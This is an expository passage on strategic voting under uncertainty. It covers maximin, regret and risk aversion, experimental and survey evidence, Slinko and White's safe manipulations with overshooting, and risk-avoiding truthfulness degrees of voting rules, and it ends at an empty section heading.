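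*Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (Meir, 2018) relaxes the conditions for reaching an equilibrium. Voters may differ in how uncertain they are and may start from any ballots, provided that they change their votes one at a time. If the electorate is so large that each vote is negligible, any group may change its votes at once. But the result depends on voters changing their votes only when doing so is sure not to leave them worse off. If they instead try to minimise their worst possible regret, an equilibrium may not exist.

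An equilibrium in this sense is a set of ballots that nobody has a safe reason to change, so it may not be a Nash equilibrium. In the 2-approval election, if voters 1 and 2 each think the other might cast either ballot, neither ballot locally dominates the other. All four combinations are therefore equilibria, just as all four were rationalizable. If the two voters start with sincere ballots, they keep them and c wins.

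### Degrees of doubt

In the local-dominance model, voters treat each result as either possible or impossible. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) lets voters have degrees of uncertainty about the result. For example, a poll of 30 voters might give three candidates 10, 9 and 11 votes. A voter could give a weight of 0.5 to the set of scores closest to the poll, 0.3 to a wider set that includes them, and 0.2 to a still wider set. Within each set, the voter has no view about which scores are more likely.

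The voter counts a change of ballot as 1 if it leads to a winner they prefer, −1 if it leads to a winner they like less, and 0 if it has no effect. For each set of possible scores, the voter takes a weighted average of the worst and best results, then averages across the sets using the sets' own weights. Surugue and Destercke prove that voters under plurality reach an equilibrium if they give more than half the weight to the worst result and trust scores less the further they are from the poll. They show that such voters change their ballots only when local dominance over some smaller set of scores would also justify it, so Meir's theorem for voters who move one at a time applies.

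They also argue that voters may never settle if they treat all nearby scores as equally likely and switch whenever switching would help in more cases than it would hurt. That may be right, but their ten-voter example doesn't show it. At one step, a voter leaves their favourite, c, for their second choice, a, when a and c have 3 votes each and the other two candidates have 2 each. With at most one vote added or removed, only a or c can win, so the switch could never help this voter.

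Under the same method, voters 1 and 2 have a reason to manipulate, which they lacked under local dominance. Suppose each gives a weight w to the other casting the ballot shown in the last poll, and the remaining weight to the other casting either ballot. If the poll shows sincere ballots, manipulating scores at least w − (1 − w), which is positive if w is more than a half. If they move one at a time, one of them manipulates, the other sees this and stays sincere, and b wins. If they both respond to the same poll, both manipulate and a wins.

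## Risk aversion and the decision to vote sincerely

If voters 3 and 4 are sincere, either voter 1 or voter 2 can rule out a win for candidate a by voting sincerely. Elkind and colleagues therefore say that a risk-averse voter 1 should not manipulate if voter 2 might do the same. But this advice doesn't follow from every meaning of "risk-averse".

The table shows voter 1's utility from each ballot, with the winner in brackets. As before, the utilities are 1 for b, x for c and 0 for a.

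| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2 is sincere | Voter 2 manipulates | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | x (c) | 1 (b) | x | 1 − x |
| Manipulative | 1 (b) | 0 (a) | 0 | 1 |

### The worst result and the largest regret

One cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the ballot whose worst possible result is least bad. A sincere ballot can do no worse than c, while a manipulative one can elect a, so a voter who follows maximin votes sincerely. The voter can apply the rule knowing only their own ranking, without judging how likely voter 2 is to manipulate.

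To use maximin, voter 1 does need a view about which ballots the others might cast. If voter 1 thought any ballots were possible, voter 1 would have to consider the case where the others all approve a and divide their second approvals between b and c. Then a would win whatever voter 1 did, so both ballots would have the same worst result and maximin could not choose between them.

A second rule, minimax regret, is to choose the ballot whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a voter gets and the best they could have got, given what the others did. If both voters are sincere, voter 1 gets c but could have had b, a regret of 1 − x. If both manipulate, voter 1 gets a but could have had b, a regret of 1. The rule therefore again selects the sincere ballot. Meir notes that regret can depend on how strongly a voter feels as well as on their ranking, but in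 this example strength of feeling doesn't change the choice, because 1 − x is less than 1 for every x above 0.

The pessimistic voters in Surugue and Destercke's model follow a slightly different rule. They compare each possible change with the ballot they already hold, and switch only if the worst average result of the change is not a loss. If voter 1 has no idea what voter 2 will do, a sincere voter 1 stays sincere under this rule. A voter 1 who is already manipulating also keeps the same ballot, because returning to a sincere one could replace b with c. Under maximin or minimax regret, voter 1 votes sincerely whichever ballot they start with.

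### Adding probabilities

Most economists use a third approach, in which the voter weighs the utility of each result by its probability and picks the ballot with the higher average. Voter 1 should then manipulate only if the probability that voter 2 manipulates is below (1 − x)/(2 − x), which follows from the calculation behind the mixed equilibrium. That limit is 0.47 for x = 0.1, 0.33 for x = 0.5, and 0.09 for x = 0.9.

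The limit is always below one half, so a voter who thinks voter 2 is equally likely to manipulate or vote sincerely should vote sincerely. But a voter with better information may have reason to manipulate. Suppose voter 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that voter 2 is ideological and would never misreport a ranking. The chance that voter 2 manipulates is then at most 30%. If x is 0.5, that is low enough that voter 1 should manipulate, whatever a strategic voter 2 would do.

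In this approach, people are risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose someone pays voter 1 £1 if b wins, 50p if c wins and nothing if a wins. A voter who cares only about the average payment has x = 0.5. A risk-averse voter whose utility is the square root of the payment has x = 0.71, and the limit falls from 33% to 23%. This voter needs more confidence that voter 2 will be sincere, but will still manipulate if the chance of a clash is, say, 10%. Elkind and colleagues' advice is therefore right for a voter who follows maximin or minimax regret, but whether it is right for a voter who weighs probabilities depends on those probabilities.

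These approaches suit different situations. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, applies the distinction to voters who are unsure of the parties' positions. Voter 1's situation is closer to uncertainty, since the rankings don't give a probability that voter 2 will manipulate.

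### Caution or a liking for c

When voters weigh probabilities, x is the probability at which a voter is indifferent between c for certain and a gamble that elects b with probability x and a otherwise. One voter might have x = 0.9 because they like c almost as much as b. Another might have the same x because they dislike gambling so much that they need a 90% chance of b to risk losing c, even though they think c is no better than halfway between a and b. Both vote the same way in every election with these three candidates, so nobody can tell from their votes which of them is cautious.

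Money separates the two because it measures the value of c without a gamble. Ballots don't measure it that way, and rankings give even less information, since a voter who ranks the candidates b, c, a could have any x between 0 and 1.

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by measuring manipulation in votes instead of utility. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot would produce a result at least as good for that voter as the best manipulation. Under Borda with m candidates, m − 2 are always enough. In the earlier Borda election, where two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and either can elect a by manipulating, one more voter with that ranking would be enough. Candidate a would then win however many of the three ranked c above b, so their manipulations could not clash.

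Voters 1 and 2 can't avoid their gamble by adding sincere ballots like theirs. Under 2-approval, each extra ballot adds a point to both b and c, so b never catches up with c. Berker and colleagues show that under any rule that awards points by position and gives first and second place the same number of points, no number of extra votes is guaranteed to be enough.

### Two cautious voters

If voters 1 and 2 are both cautious, c wins and their ballots are not an equilibrium. In hindsight, either of them could have manipulated safely.

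Sincere voting under maximin also depends on each voter being unsure what the other will do. Suppose voter 1 knows that voter 2 follows maximin and will therefore vote sincerely. Manipulating is now certain to elect b, so voter 1 should manipulate under maximin. If voter 2 reasons the same way about voter 1, both manipulate and a wins.

How much the two voters lose by being cautious depends on x:

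| Value of c to both voters (x) | Manipulate if the other's chance of doing so is below | Average utility if both are sincere | Average utility in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With x = 0.9, a cautious voter gives up almost nothing by voting sincerely. In the mixed equilibrium, each voter manipulates one time in eleven, c wins about 83% of the time, and a wins less than 1% of the time. An observer would see little difference between these voters and two who always vote sincerely.

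With x = 0.1, the same caution is a poor choice, because candidate c is barely better than a and the voters give up a good chance of electing b to guarantee c. In the mixed equilibrium, b wins half the time and a wins 22% of the time. A voter who follows maximin votes sincerely in both cases, because the rule ignores how much better one candidate is than another.

### Knowing preferences and knowing ballots

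Voter 1 knows everybody's ranking but not how voter 2 will vote. Slinko and White mention their earlier suggestion that voters in this position will act according to their attitude to uncertainty.

Voters in larger elections usually don't know how everyone else will vote. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, ask how many other people's ballots a voter would need to know to manipulate without risk. They assume that voters avoid all risk and consider an insincere ballot only if it could help them and could never hurt them, however the unknown voters vote. They look for the smallest number of known ballots that is enough in at least one election, so knowing that many may not be enough in others.

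Under plurality, a voter must know how just over half of the electorate will vote before she can manipulate without risk. Suppose there are 100 voters, and one of them, Alice, ranks c first, b second and a third. She knows how 51 of the others will vote: 50 for a and one for b. Even if the remaining 48 all vote for c, Alice's vote would bring c to only 49, so c cannot win. If those 48 vote for b instead, Alice's vote would tie b with a. Switching to b can therefore help her and cannot hurt her.

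If she knew only 50 ballots, all for a, the other 49 voters might all support c. Her sincere vote would then tie c with a, while switching to b would make a win outright. Hartman and colleagues prove that under plurality with five or more voters, knowing half of the ballots or fewer is never enough to be sure that switching is safe.

Voters need less information if each votes against one candidate, which with three candidates is the same as 2-approval. With 100 voters and three candidates, knowing 32 to 34 ballots can be enough, because votes against a candidate concentrate quickly and a fairly small number can show that someone cannot win. Apart from small differences, all rules that award points by position require knowing between roughly n/m and n/2 ballots for n voters and m candidates, with voting against one candidate at the low end.

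In the four-voter election, voter 1 can be fairly sure how two of the other three will vote, so the risk in manipulating comes mainly from the third, voter 2. If voter 2 showed voter 1 a completed sincere ballot before handing it in, manipulating would carry no risk.

Organisers might also use uncertainty to discourage manipulation. Hartman and colleagues suggest a rule that usually runs plurality but occasionally picks a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. Manipulation would then be risky, because anyone who had abandoned their favourite might lose by it. They doubt that voters would accept this rule in an important election. It also works only if manipulators move their favourite out of first place, which voters 1 and 2 don't need to do. If they ranked the candidates b, a, c, drawing either of them would still elect b.

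*Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) studies voters who don't know which rule will apply to their ballots. That uncertainty may also make voters cautious.

### When the insincere vote is the cautious one

Elkind and colleagues' advice depends on voter 1 having something to lose. The sincere winner, c, is voter 1's second choice, and manipulating could replace c with someone worse. A voter whose last choice wins when everyone votes sincerely cannot end up with a worse winner, so Slinko and White call a useful insincere vote by that voter an escape.

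For example, in the three-voter plurality election at the start, voter 3's last choice, a, wins unless voter 3 votes for b instead of c. The worst result of a sincere vote is therefore a, so maximin gives voter 3 no reason to vote sincerely.

Caution is sometimes a reason to vote insincerely. In an example from Surugue and Destercke, three voters use plurality voting, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 3 will certainly vote for c. Voter 1 will vote for a or b, and is at least as likely to choose a as b. Voter 2 prefers b to c and c to a.

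| Voter 2's ballot | Voter 1 votes for a | Voter 1 votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| b (sincere) | a, on the tie-break | b |
| c | c | c |

Voting for c guarantees that c wins, while voting for b could elect either voter 2's first choice or last choice. A voter who follows maximin therefore votes insincerely, for c. A voter who follows minimax regret does so only if x is above one half, because the largest regret is x from voting for b and 1 − x from voting for c.

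Surugue and Destercke score a switch from −1 for a worse winner to 1 for a better one. Voter 1 votes for candidate a at least half the time, so switching to c scores between 0 and 1 on average. They give one third of the weight to the lower figure, which makes the score 2/3, so voter 2 switches. Even a voter who looked only at the lower figure would not object to switching, because that figure is 0.

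But the count treats every gain and loss as equal, which matters if voter 2 likes c only slightly more than a. With utilities 1, x and 0, the worst average gain from switching is x − 0.5. For x = 0.1 that is a loss of 0.4, and switching is no longer worthwhile even if this lower figure gets a third of the weight.

Caution can also favour an insincere vote in a plurality election with two manipulators who want different winners. Voter 1 wants a and voter 2 wants b, and c wins unless exactly one of them gives way. Either ballot can lead to c winning, so maximin does not distinguish between them. Under minimax regret, both voters stand firm, because the largest regret from standing firm is y, the value of the second choice, while the largest from giving way is 1. If both follow this rule, c wins.

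A voter who weighs probabilities, however, should give way if the chance that the other gives way is below y/(1 + y), a threshold that rises with y. Risk aversion raises y, so it makes a voter more willing to abandon their favourite. In the 2-approval election, by contrast, it made manipulation less attractive.

### Caution in the laboratory

Kuzmics and Rodenburger (2019), in *A case of evolutionarily stable attainable equilibrium in the laboratory*, found something like this in data from an experiment that Robert Forsythe and colleagues published in 1993. In each of 24 rounds, the experimenters divided 28 people at random into two groups of 14. Each group voted by plurality, with random tie-breaking, and everyone's payment depended on the winner:

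| Role | Number in each group | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 4 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| B's supporters | 4 | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| C's supporters | 6 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

The eight supporters of A and B could defeat C by voting together, but they needed at least seven votes for one candidate to win outright, or six to tie. Kuzmics and Rodenburger looked for an equilibrium in which all eight have the same probability of voting for their favourite, and otherwise vote for the other of A and B. If people care only about their average payment, they vote for their favourite 66% of the time in the only such equilibrium that survives small changes in behaviour.

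In the experiment, they did so 57% of the time, excluding the few who abstained or voted for C. The difference is too large to be due to chance. They still did poorly, since A and B each won only three of the 48 elections.

Kuzmics and Rodenburger can match the 57% exactly by assuming that people valued the $0.90 payment as if it were $1.07 and the other two at face value. On a scale from 0 to 1, that raises the value of the second choice from 0.70 to 0.87. People this cautious give way more often, as in the two-voter game.

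A model will always fit a single observation if one number in it can be adjusted to match, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. A second session, in which people took an opinion poll before each election, was a better test. With the same adjustment for risk aversion, the equilibrium prediction was consistent with the data, but over the rounds behaviour seemed to move towards the prediction for people who are not risk-averse.

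The adjustment also implies more risk aversion than most experiments find. Kuzmics and Rodenburger prefer the explanation that people treated the election as a coordination challenge and cared less about which of the two candidates won. As with x, the votes aren't enough to separate this explanation from risk aversion.

*Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) tested how people vote when some ballots are still to come. Under approval voting, each voter may approve as many candidates as they like. In a scenario with one winner and a disliked candidate, the strategy that the paper calls regret minimisation was used by few:

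| Ballots still missing | Truthful | Voted only for the best candidate | Regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8% | 46.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 36.5% | 35.6% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 23.1% | 17.3% |

More people used regret minimisation when three ballots were missing, but they were still a minority, even though it gave the highest payoff in most versions of the scenario.

Georgantzis, Passarelli and their co-authors ran a related experiment on which voting rules people prefer. More risk-averse people wanted decisions to require a larger majority, which protects them from being outvoted. People who were more confident about how others would vote wanted a smaller one.

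### Surveys of voters' attitudes to risk

Martin (2021), in *Risk aversion and strategic voting*, found in surveys from the United Kingdom and Canada that risk-averse voters were less likely to vote strategically. Martin's explanation is that voting for a favourite party is certain to give the voter some satisfaction, while a strategic vote benefits the voter only if it affects the result. This explanation doesn't involve manipulators interfering with one another. The article has a published erratum.

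That explanation makes sincere voting the safe choice, but for a supporter of a tiny party, the safe choice might be to vote for a different one. *Risk aversion and the gender gap in the vote* (2022) treats avoiding parties that have no chance of winning seats as a sign of risk aversion, and reports that women avoid them more than men do.

In countries with coalition governments, voters are also unsure which government a party will join. *Coalition-directed Voting under Uncertainty* (Bahnsen, Stoetzer and Gschwend, 2025) treats a vote for a party as a lottery over the governments it might join. Suppose a voter rates possible governments from 0 to 10. One party is sure to join a government the voter rates 5, and another is equally likely to join one rated 2 or one rated 8. Both parties average 5, but a risk-averse voter prefers the first because its outcome is certain.

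Bahnsen and colleagues tested this with pre-election surveys from Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Sweden. They report 17 surveys from 13 campaigns when describing the data, but 19 from 15 in the introduction. Respondents had rated possible coalitions and said how likely each was. From these answers, the researchers calculated the average rating of each party's possible governments and how widely the ratings varied. Among parties with the same average, respondents were less likely to support those whose ratings varied more.

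This pattern might have other causes, so they also ran an experiment during the 2021 German election. They described to each respondent either a party whose coalition was certain or one with several possible coalitions. Both had the same average rating, based on the respondent's own earlier ratings. Respondents were more willing to vote for the party whose coalition was certain. This is risk aversion in the economists' sense, and it could lead voters away from their favourite party if its plans are unclear.

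Results from studies of unclear policy positions are more mixed. Many models assume that a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between their position and the party's. Dissatisfaction is then 1 for a party certain to be one step away, but averages 2 for a party equally likely to be zero or two steps away, although the average distance is the same.

In *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate* (2007), Adam Berinsky and Jeffrey Lewis found that American voters were less risk-averse than this assumption implies. Bahnsen and colleagues also cite a 2009 study in which Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found through experiments that voters were neutral towards risk or even drawn to it.

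## Manipulations that backfire and manipulations that are safe

Voters 1 and 2 go wrong if both manipulate when only one should. In a larger electorate a single voter can rarely change the winner, but a group of like-minded voters often can, and the number who manipulate may be too large or too small. Slinko and White study this problem in a simplified setting, where a group of voters share a ranking and are all considering the same insincere ballot, while everyone else votes sincerely. Each member knows everybody's preferences but not which of the others will cast the insincere ballot.

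A voter in this setting has an incentive to vote strategically if some set of voters with the same ranking, including this one, would get a better winner by all casting the insincere ballot. The voter may be powerless alone, and so may not be a manipulator in the usual sense. Three definitions follow:

- The group can overshoot if some number of insincere ballots improves on the sincere result but a larger number produces a winner they like less than the sincere one.
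- The group can undershoot if some number of insincere ballots improves on the sincere result but a smaller number produces a winner they like less than the sincere one.
- An insincere vote is safe if the winner is never worse for the group than the sincere winner, whichever of its members also cast that vote.

Slinko and White got the idea from watching voters in New Zealand's 2005 general election. Their 2008 paper ends with a story about a barber who once voted for a fringe party in protest but would have been horrified if it had formed the government.

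### Eighty voters

In one of their examples, a first place is worth three points and a second place one point.

| | 30 voters | 20 voters | 30 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b | c |
| Second choice | b | a | b |
| Third choice | c | c | a |

If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 120 points to 110 for a and 90 for c. The 30 voters who rank a first can't give a any more points, but each can move a point from b to c by reporting a, c, b. No other voters have an incentive to vote insincerely.

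| Number who report a, c, b | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 120 | 90 | b |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 100 | a and b tie |
| 15 | 110 | 105 | 105 | a |
| 20 | 110 | 100 | 110 | a and c tie |
| 21 | 110 | 99 | 111 | c |
| 30 | 110 | 90 | 120 | c |

Candidate *a* wins outright if 11 to 19 voters do this. If 21 or more do it, their last choice wins.

The cases k = 0, 15 and 30 are all Nash equilibria, with three different winners. One changed ballot can close the gap between two candidates by at most six points, so nobody can overturn the ten-point leads at k = 0 and k = 30. At k = 15 the lead is only five points, but no voter who wants to overturn it can. The supporters of b give a only one point, and taking it away leaves a ahead with 109. The supporters of c give a nothing, and if one of them ranks b first, b reaches only 107.

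Suppose that only the 30 voters are players, each choosing between these two ballots, and that ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. Then every number k of insincere ballots gives an equilibrium except 9, where one more would elect a, and 21, where one fewer would. Of the roughly one billion possible combinations of the voters' ballots, 97% are equilibria. Maximin doesn't help them choose between the two ballots either, because c can win whichever one a voter casts.

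### Tossing coins in a large group

Tossing coins helps these voters much more than it helped voters 1 and 2. If each of the 30 tosses a fair coin, a wins outright about 90% of the time and ties for first about 6% of the time, while b and c each win about 2% of the time. With ten times as many voters in the same proportions, a would fail to win in fewer than one in 100 million elections, because the share of heads in a large group is almost always close to one half.

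A fair coin is not quite an equilibrium. With alphabetical tie-breaking, one voter's choice matters only if exactly 9 of the other 29 report a, c, b, when joining them elects a instead of b, or if exactly 20 do, when joining them elects c instead of a. With fair coins the two cases are equally likely, but the second does more harm than the first does good. Let a be worth 1 to these voters, b worth x and c worth 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each manipulates with the probability p that satisfies

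(1 − x)(1 − p)¹¹ = p¹¹.

When x = 0.5, p is about 48% and a wins about 95% of the time, while the two voters in the 2-approval election get their favourite only 44% of the time.

The 30 voters therefore need to agree only on roughly how many of them act, not on who. They still need some way to get about half of them to do so. Slinko and White imagine a public figure who asks like-minded voters to cast a particular insincere ballot, and note that only some would respond. In this election, the appeal would succeed if 15 of the 30 responded and would elect c if 25 did.

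### When too few voters act

Undershooting under Borda requires at least four candidates. Slinko and White's example has 41 voters and five candidates, so each ballot gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 | b, c, a, d, e |
| 14 | c, a, b, e, d |
| 2 | c, e, d, b, a |
| 10 | d, a, b, e, c |

Sincere ballots give b 110 points, c 109 and a 102, and the other two are far behind. The last ten voters want d, who has no chance, and would prefer a to b. If k of them report a, d, e, b, c, then a gains k points and b loses k, while c stays on 109:

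| Number who act | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 110 | 109 | b |
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 109 | c |
| 8 | 110 | 102 | 109 | a |
| 10 | 112 | 100 | 109 | a |

If between two and six of these ten voters cast insincere ballots, the winner is c, whom they rank last. If eight or more do, the winner is a, their second choice. This problem is easier to solve than overshooting because all ten can follow the same advice. If they all vote insincerely, a wins, and none of them gains by going back to a sincere ballot.

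Overshooting can also occur with two rounds of voting. In another of their examples, 23 voters choose by plurality, followed by a run-off between the top two. Four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, six rank them a, c, b, seven rank them b, a, c, and six rank them c, b, a. If all vote sincerely, a and b reach the run-off and b wins 13 to 10. If two of the four voters who rank the candidates a, b, c vote for c in the first round, c takes b's place in the run-off and loses to a, 17 to 6. But if all four do it, a is eliminated and c, their last choice, beats b 12 to 11.

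Under simple plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, a manipulation by like-minded voters cannot backfire. They all move from their favourite to the same second candidate, who is the only one who can replace the sincere winner. Slinko and White give the example of someone who ranked Nader, Gore, Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, for whom a vote for Gore was safe. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, while 97,488 people there voted for Nader. Many people who could safely vote insincerely may still not do so.

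### Every reasonable rule sometimes allows a safe manipulation

In the 80-voter election, the only useful insincere vote is unsafe, so a cautious voter would vote sincerely. Slinko and White prove that no voting rule guarantees this in every election if at least three candidates can win and no voter is a dictator, because there is always some profile at which a voter has an incentive to cast a safe insincere vote. Their 2013 revision adds that this voter can be one who is able to change the winner alone, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

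The proof starts from that theorem, which guarantees a useful insincere vote at some profile. If the vote is safe, the proof is complete. If it is unsafe, Slinko and White use it to find another profile where a safe insincere vote exists.

Undershooting leads directly to such a profile. In the 41-voter election, suppose that six of the ten voters sincerely rank the candidates a, d, e, b, c. Sincere voting then elects c, the last choice of the four who still rank d first. With alphabetical tie-breaking, a wins if one or more of these four report a, d, e, b, c. The same construction works for any rule. One takes the largest group whose switching gives a worse result than if everyone switched, and supposes that its members sincerely hold the ranking they were going to report. Any further switch then gives a result at least as good as if everyone switched, and therefore better than the current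 one.

Overshooting is harder. With three candidates, suppose some voters rank them a, b, c. Candidate b wins if they all vote sincerely, a wins if some of them switch to another ballot, and c wins if all of them switch. Suppose the other ballot is b, a, c, and that this is now the sincere ranking of all these voters. Sincere voting then elects c, their last choice, and some of them can elect a by reporting a, b, c. This manipulation is safe because it is an escape from their last choice. A similar argument works if the other ballot is b, c, a or c, b, a.

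That leaves a, c, b, as in the 80-voter election, and c, a, b. Here Slinko and White change the ballots of one group of voters after another. Each change either gives some voters a safe insincere vote or, if it doesn't, determines the winner. If they find no safe vote, they can divide the electorate into two blocs, each voting as one person, so that neither bloc is a dictator. They then check case by case that every such two-voter rule has a safe manipulation. The result for three candidates extends to more, because putting one candidate last on every ballot leaves a rule for the rest.

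Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this one gives no indication of how common such profiles are.

### When voters with other rankings manipulate too

A vote that is safe in Slinko and White's sense can still be a mistake. Their definition compares the result with the winner when everyone is sincere, but a voter wants to know whether a sincere ballot would have done better given how the others voted. The definition also assumes that voters with other rankings are sincere.

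Their example of 94 voters using Borda shows how both can matter. There are three candidates, and the numbers of voters with each ranking are:

| a, b, c | a, c, b | b, a, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Sincere voting gives b 99 points, a 96 and c 87. If at least 13 of the 15 voters who rank b last report c, a, b, then c wins, which they prefer to b. Reporting a, c, b is unsafe for the 17 voters who rank a, b, c. If between four and eight of them do so, their favourite, a, wins, but if ten or more do, their last choice, c, wins.

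Now suppose that five voters from each group manipulate at once. The scores become 91 for a, 94 for b and 97 for c, so c wins. The five from the group of 15 cast a safe vote, but if they had voted sincerely, their favourite, a, would have won with 96 points to 94 for b and 92 for c.

Even voters with the same ranking can hurt each other if each has more than one safe vote. Slinko and White describe a hypothetical case in which two voters who rank the candidates a, b, c both have two safe ballots. If both choose the same ballot, a wins, but if they choose different ones, c wins. If only one votes insincerely, b still wins.

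Elkind and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a manipulation is safe only if it never does worse than a sincere ballot, no matter which other manipulators act or what their rankings are. Under plurality, a manipulation is safe unless another manipulator would manipulate in favour of the voter's own favourite.

Manipulating under plurality can backfire because it takes a vote away from the voter's favourite. If another manipulator switches to that favourite, the favourite wins by the narrowest possible margin, and only if the first voter stays sincere. If no other manipulator would switch to the favourite, the favourite can't win, and moving a vote to a stronger candidate can only help.

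In the earlier plurality election, the first voter ranks the candidates d, a, b, c, the second ranks them a, b, d, c, and the third favours c. The first voter can manipulate to elect a, and the second can manipulate to elect b. The first voter's manipulation is safe because d is the only candidate they prefer to a, and nobody would manipulate in favour of d. The second voter's manipulation is unsafe because the first voter might be about to elect a, whom the second prefers to b.

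Elkind and colleagues give a fast method for checking whether a manipulation under 2-approval is safe, provided that voters consider only ballots that make as few changes as possible. A demoter takes a point from the current winner and gives it to another candidate. This is safe if the candidate who receives the point would stay behind the one the demoters want, even if every demoter gave it a point. In the four-voter election, a has one sincere point and there are two demoters, so a could reach 3 points, the same as b. The manipulation is unsafe because a comes before b in the tie-breaking order. If the order were b, a, c, then b would still win when voters 1 and 2 both acted, and the manipulation would be safe for both.

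Under 4-approval, deciding whether a manipulation is safe becomes coNP-complete. It is easy to check that a given combination of ballots makes the manipulation backfire, but there is no known fast way to find such a combination or rule one out. The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether some of the sets in a list of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. In the election that Elkind and colleagues construct, each element is a candidate, and each set is a manipulator whose insincere ballot gives a point to its three elements and to one extra candidate. The voter's own manipulation also gives the extra candidate a point. It backfires exactly when the sets of the other manipulators who act cover every element once, because the extra candidate then overtakes someone the voter prefers. Elkind and colleagues conjecture that 3-approval is hard too.

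Finding a safe vote is hard because the potential manipulators can have different rankings. Noam Hazon and Elkind had already shown that it is easy under k-approval when all of them have the same ranking and consider the same ballot, and a later paper showed the same for Borda. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, in which voters may consider unusual ballots, and the calculation may be easy in most real elections.

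### When other voters' ballots are unknown

All these tests assume that voters know one another's rankings. Hartman and colleagues study voters who know some of the other ballots and nothing about the rest. They call a rule risk-avoiding truthful if a voter who knows no other ballots can never manipulate without risk. The idea comes from research on dividing a cake fairly.

A rule's RAT-degree (short for risk-avoiding truthfulness) is the smallest number of other voters' ballots whose knowledge can be enough for a voter to manipulate safely. If knowing all the others is never enough, the degree is n, the number of voters. Knowing one more ballot than the degree can also be enough, because the extra ballot can be one of those that make the manipulation benefit the voter.

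The table gives the degrees for some rules that choose one winner from m candidates:

| Rule | RAT-degree | 100 voters, 3 candidates | 100 voters, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | n | 100 | 100 |
| Plurality | n/2 + 1, if n is even | 51 | 51 |
| Each voter votes against one candidate | About n/m | 32 to 34 | 9 to 11 |
| Any rule that awards points by position | From about n/m to about n/2 | 32 to 51 | 9 to 51 |

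A rule under which people vote against a candidate is easier to manipulate safely when there are more candidates. Suppose there are ten candidates and 100 voters, and Alice knows that 11 other people are voting against her last choice. The remaining 89 votes, including hers, go against the other nine candidates, so at least one of them has no more than nine votes against. Her last choice therefore can't win, and she can safely vote against her second-worst candidate instead.

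Hartman and colleagues also describe a rule with a degree of n − 1, in which a formula uses everyone's ballots to pick one voter, whose first choice wins. A voter who manipulates without knowing every other ballot always risks losing the chance to be picked. Under this odd rule, a voter can do better by staying home, because taking part may change who is picked. Hartman and colleagues ask whether a rule that has no dictator and never makes staying home the better choice can have a degree substantially above n/2.

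Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, answers part of the question. The paper covers rules that read only the first choice on each ballot and meet three conditions:

- The rule treats all voters alike.
- If everyone names the same candidate, that candidate wins.
- If a voter switches to the current winner, that candidate still wins.

Under any such rule the RAT-degree is at most half the number of voters, rounded up.

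Each condition is necessary. A dictatorship breaks the first and always electing the same candidate breaks the second, and both have degree n. A rule that breaks only the third has three candidates, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It elects the unanimous choice if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose number is the remainder when the sum of the votes is divided by three. If a voter is missing even one other ballot, the others' votes might add up to a multiple of three. The winner would then be whoever the voter names, so naming anyone but their favourite would elect someone they like less. With at least four voters, this rule has degree n − 1.

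A rule that meets the first and third conditions reaches the bound if and only if it always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters name. To see why, suppose that Alice knows fewer than half of the other ballots, with the half rounded up. She and the voters whose ballots she doesn't know then form a majority, so her favourite wins if they all name her favourite. If the members of this majority switch one at a time to the candidate she is thinking of naming insincerely, at some point her favourite stops winning. The unknown ballots might make hers the deciding switch, and then her favourite loses if she votes insincerely.

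Plurality is one such rule, so with 100 voters its degree is 50. Hartman and colleagues get 51 because they treat a tie as a separate result, better than losing and worse than winning, whereas Yoshimura's rules always produce a single winner. Suppose ties are broken in the order b, a, c, and Alice ranks the candidates c, b, a. If she knows that 50 other voters are voting for a, then c can at best tie with a and lose the tie-break. But b could tie with a and win, so she can safely vote for b.

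The measure can reverse other rankings of voting rules, because a rule that rarely rewards insincere voting may still make it safe when it does. One such rule elects a candidate only if everyone names that candidate, and otherwise keeps the status quo. An earlier paper had found that, when there are more voters than candidates, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles among rules that use only first choices, treat voters alike and let every candidate win sometimes. Yoshimura shows that its RAT-degree is 1. If Alice learns that one other person is naming her second choice, her favourite can no longer win. If she prefers her second choice to the status quo, naming it can only help.

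The same measure works for committees. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) studies Proportional Approval Voting, under which each additional winner a voter approves adds less to the committee's score. Voters can gain by leaving out an approved candidate who is sure to win, so that their ballot counts more toward their other approved candidates. With n voters and k seats, knowing n/k ballots, rounded up, can be enough to do this safely. For 100 voters and ten seats, that is ten ballots.

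### Manipulations that are obvious

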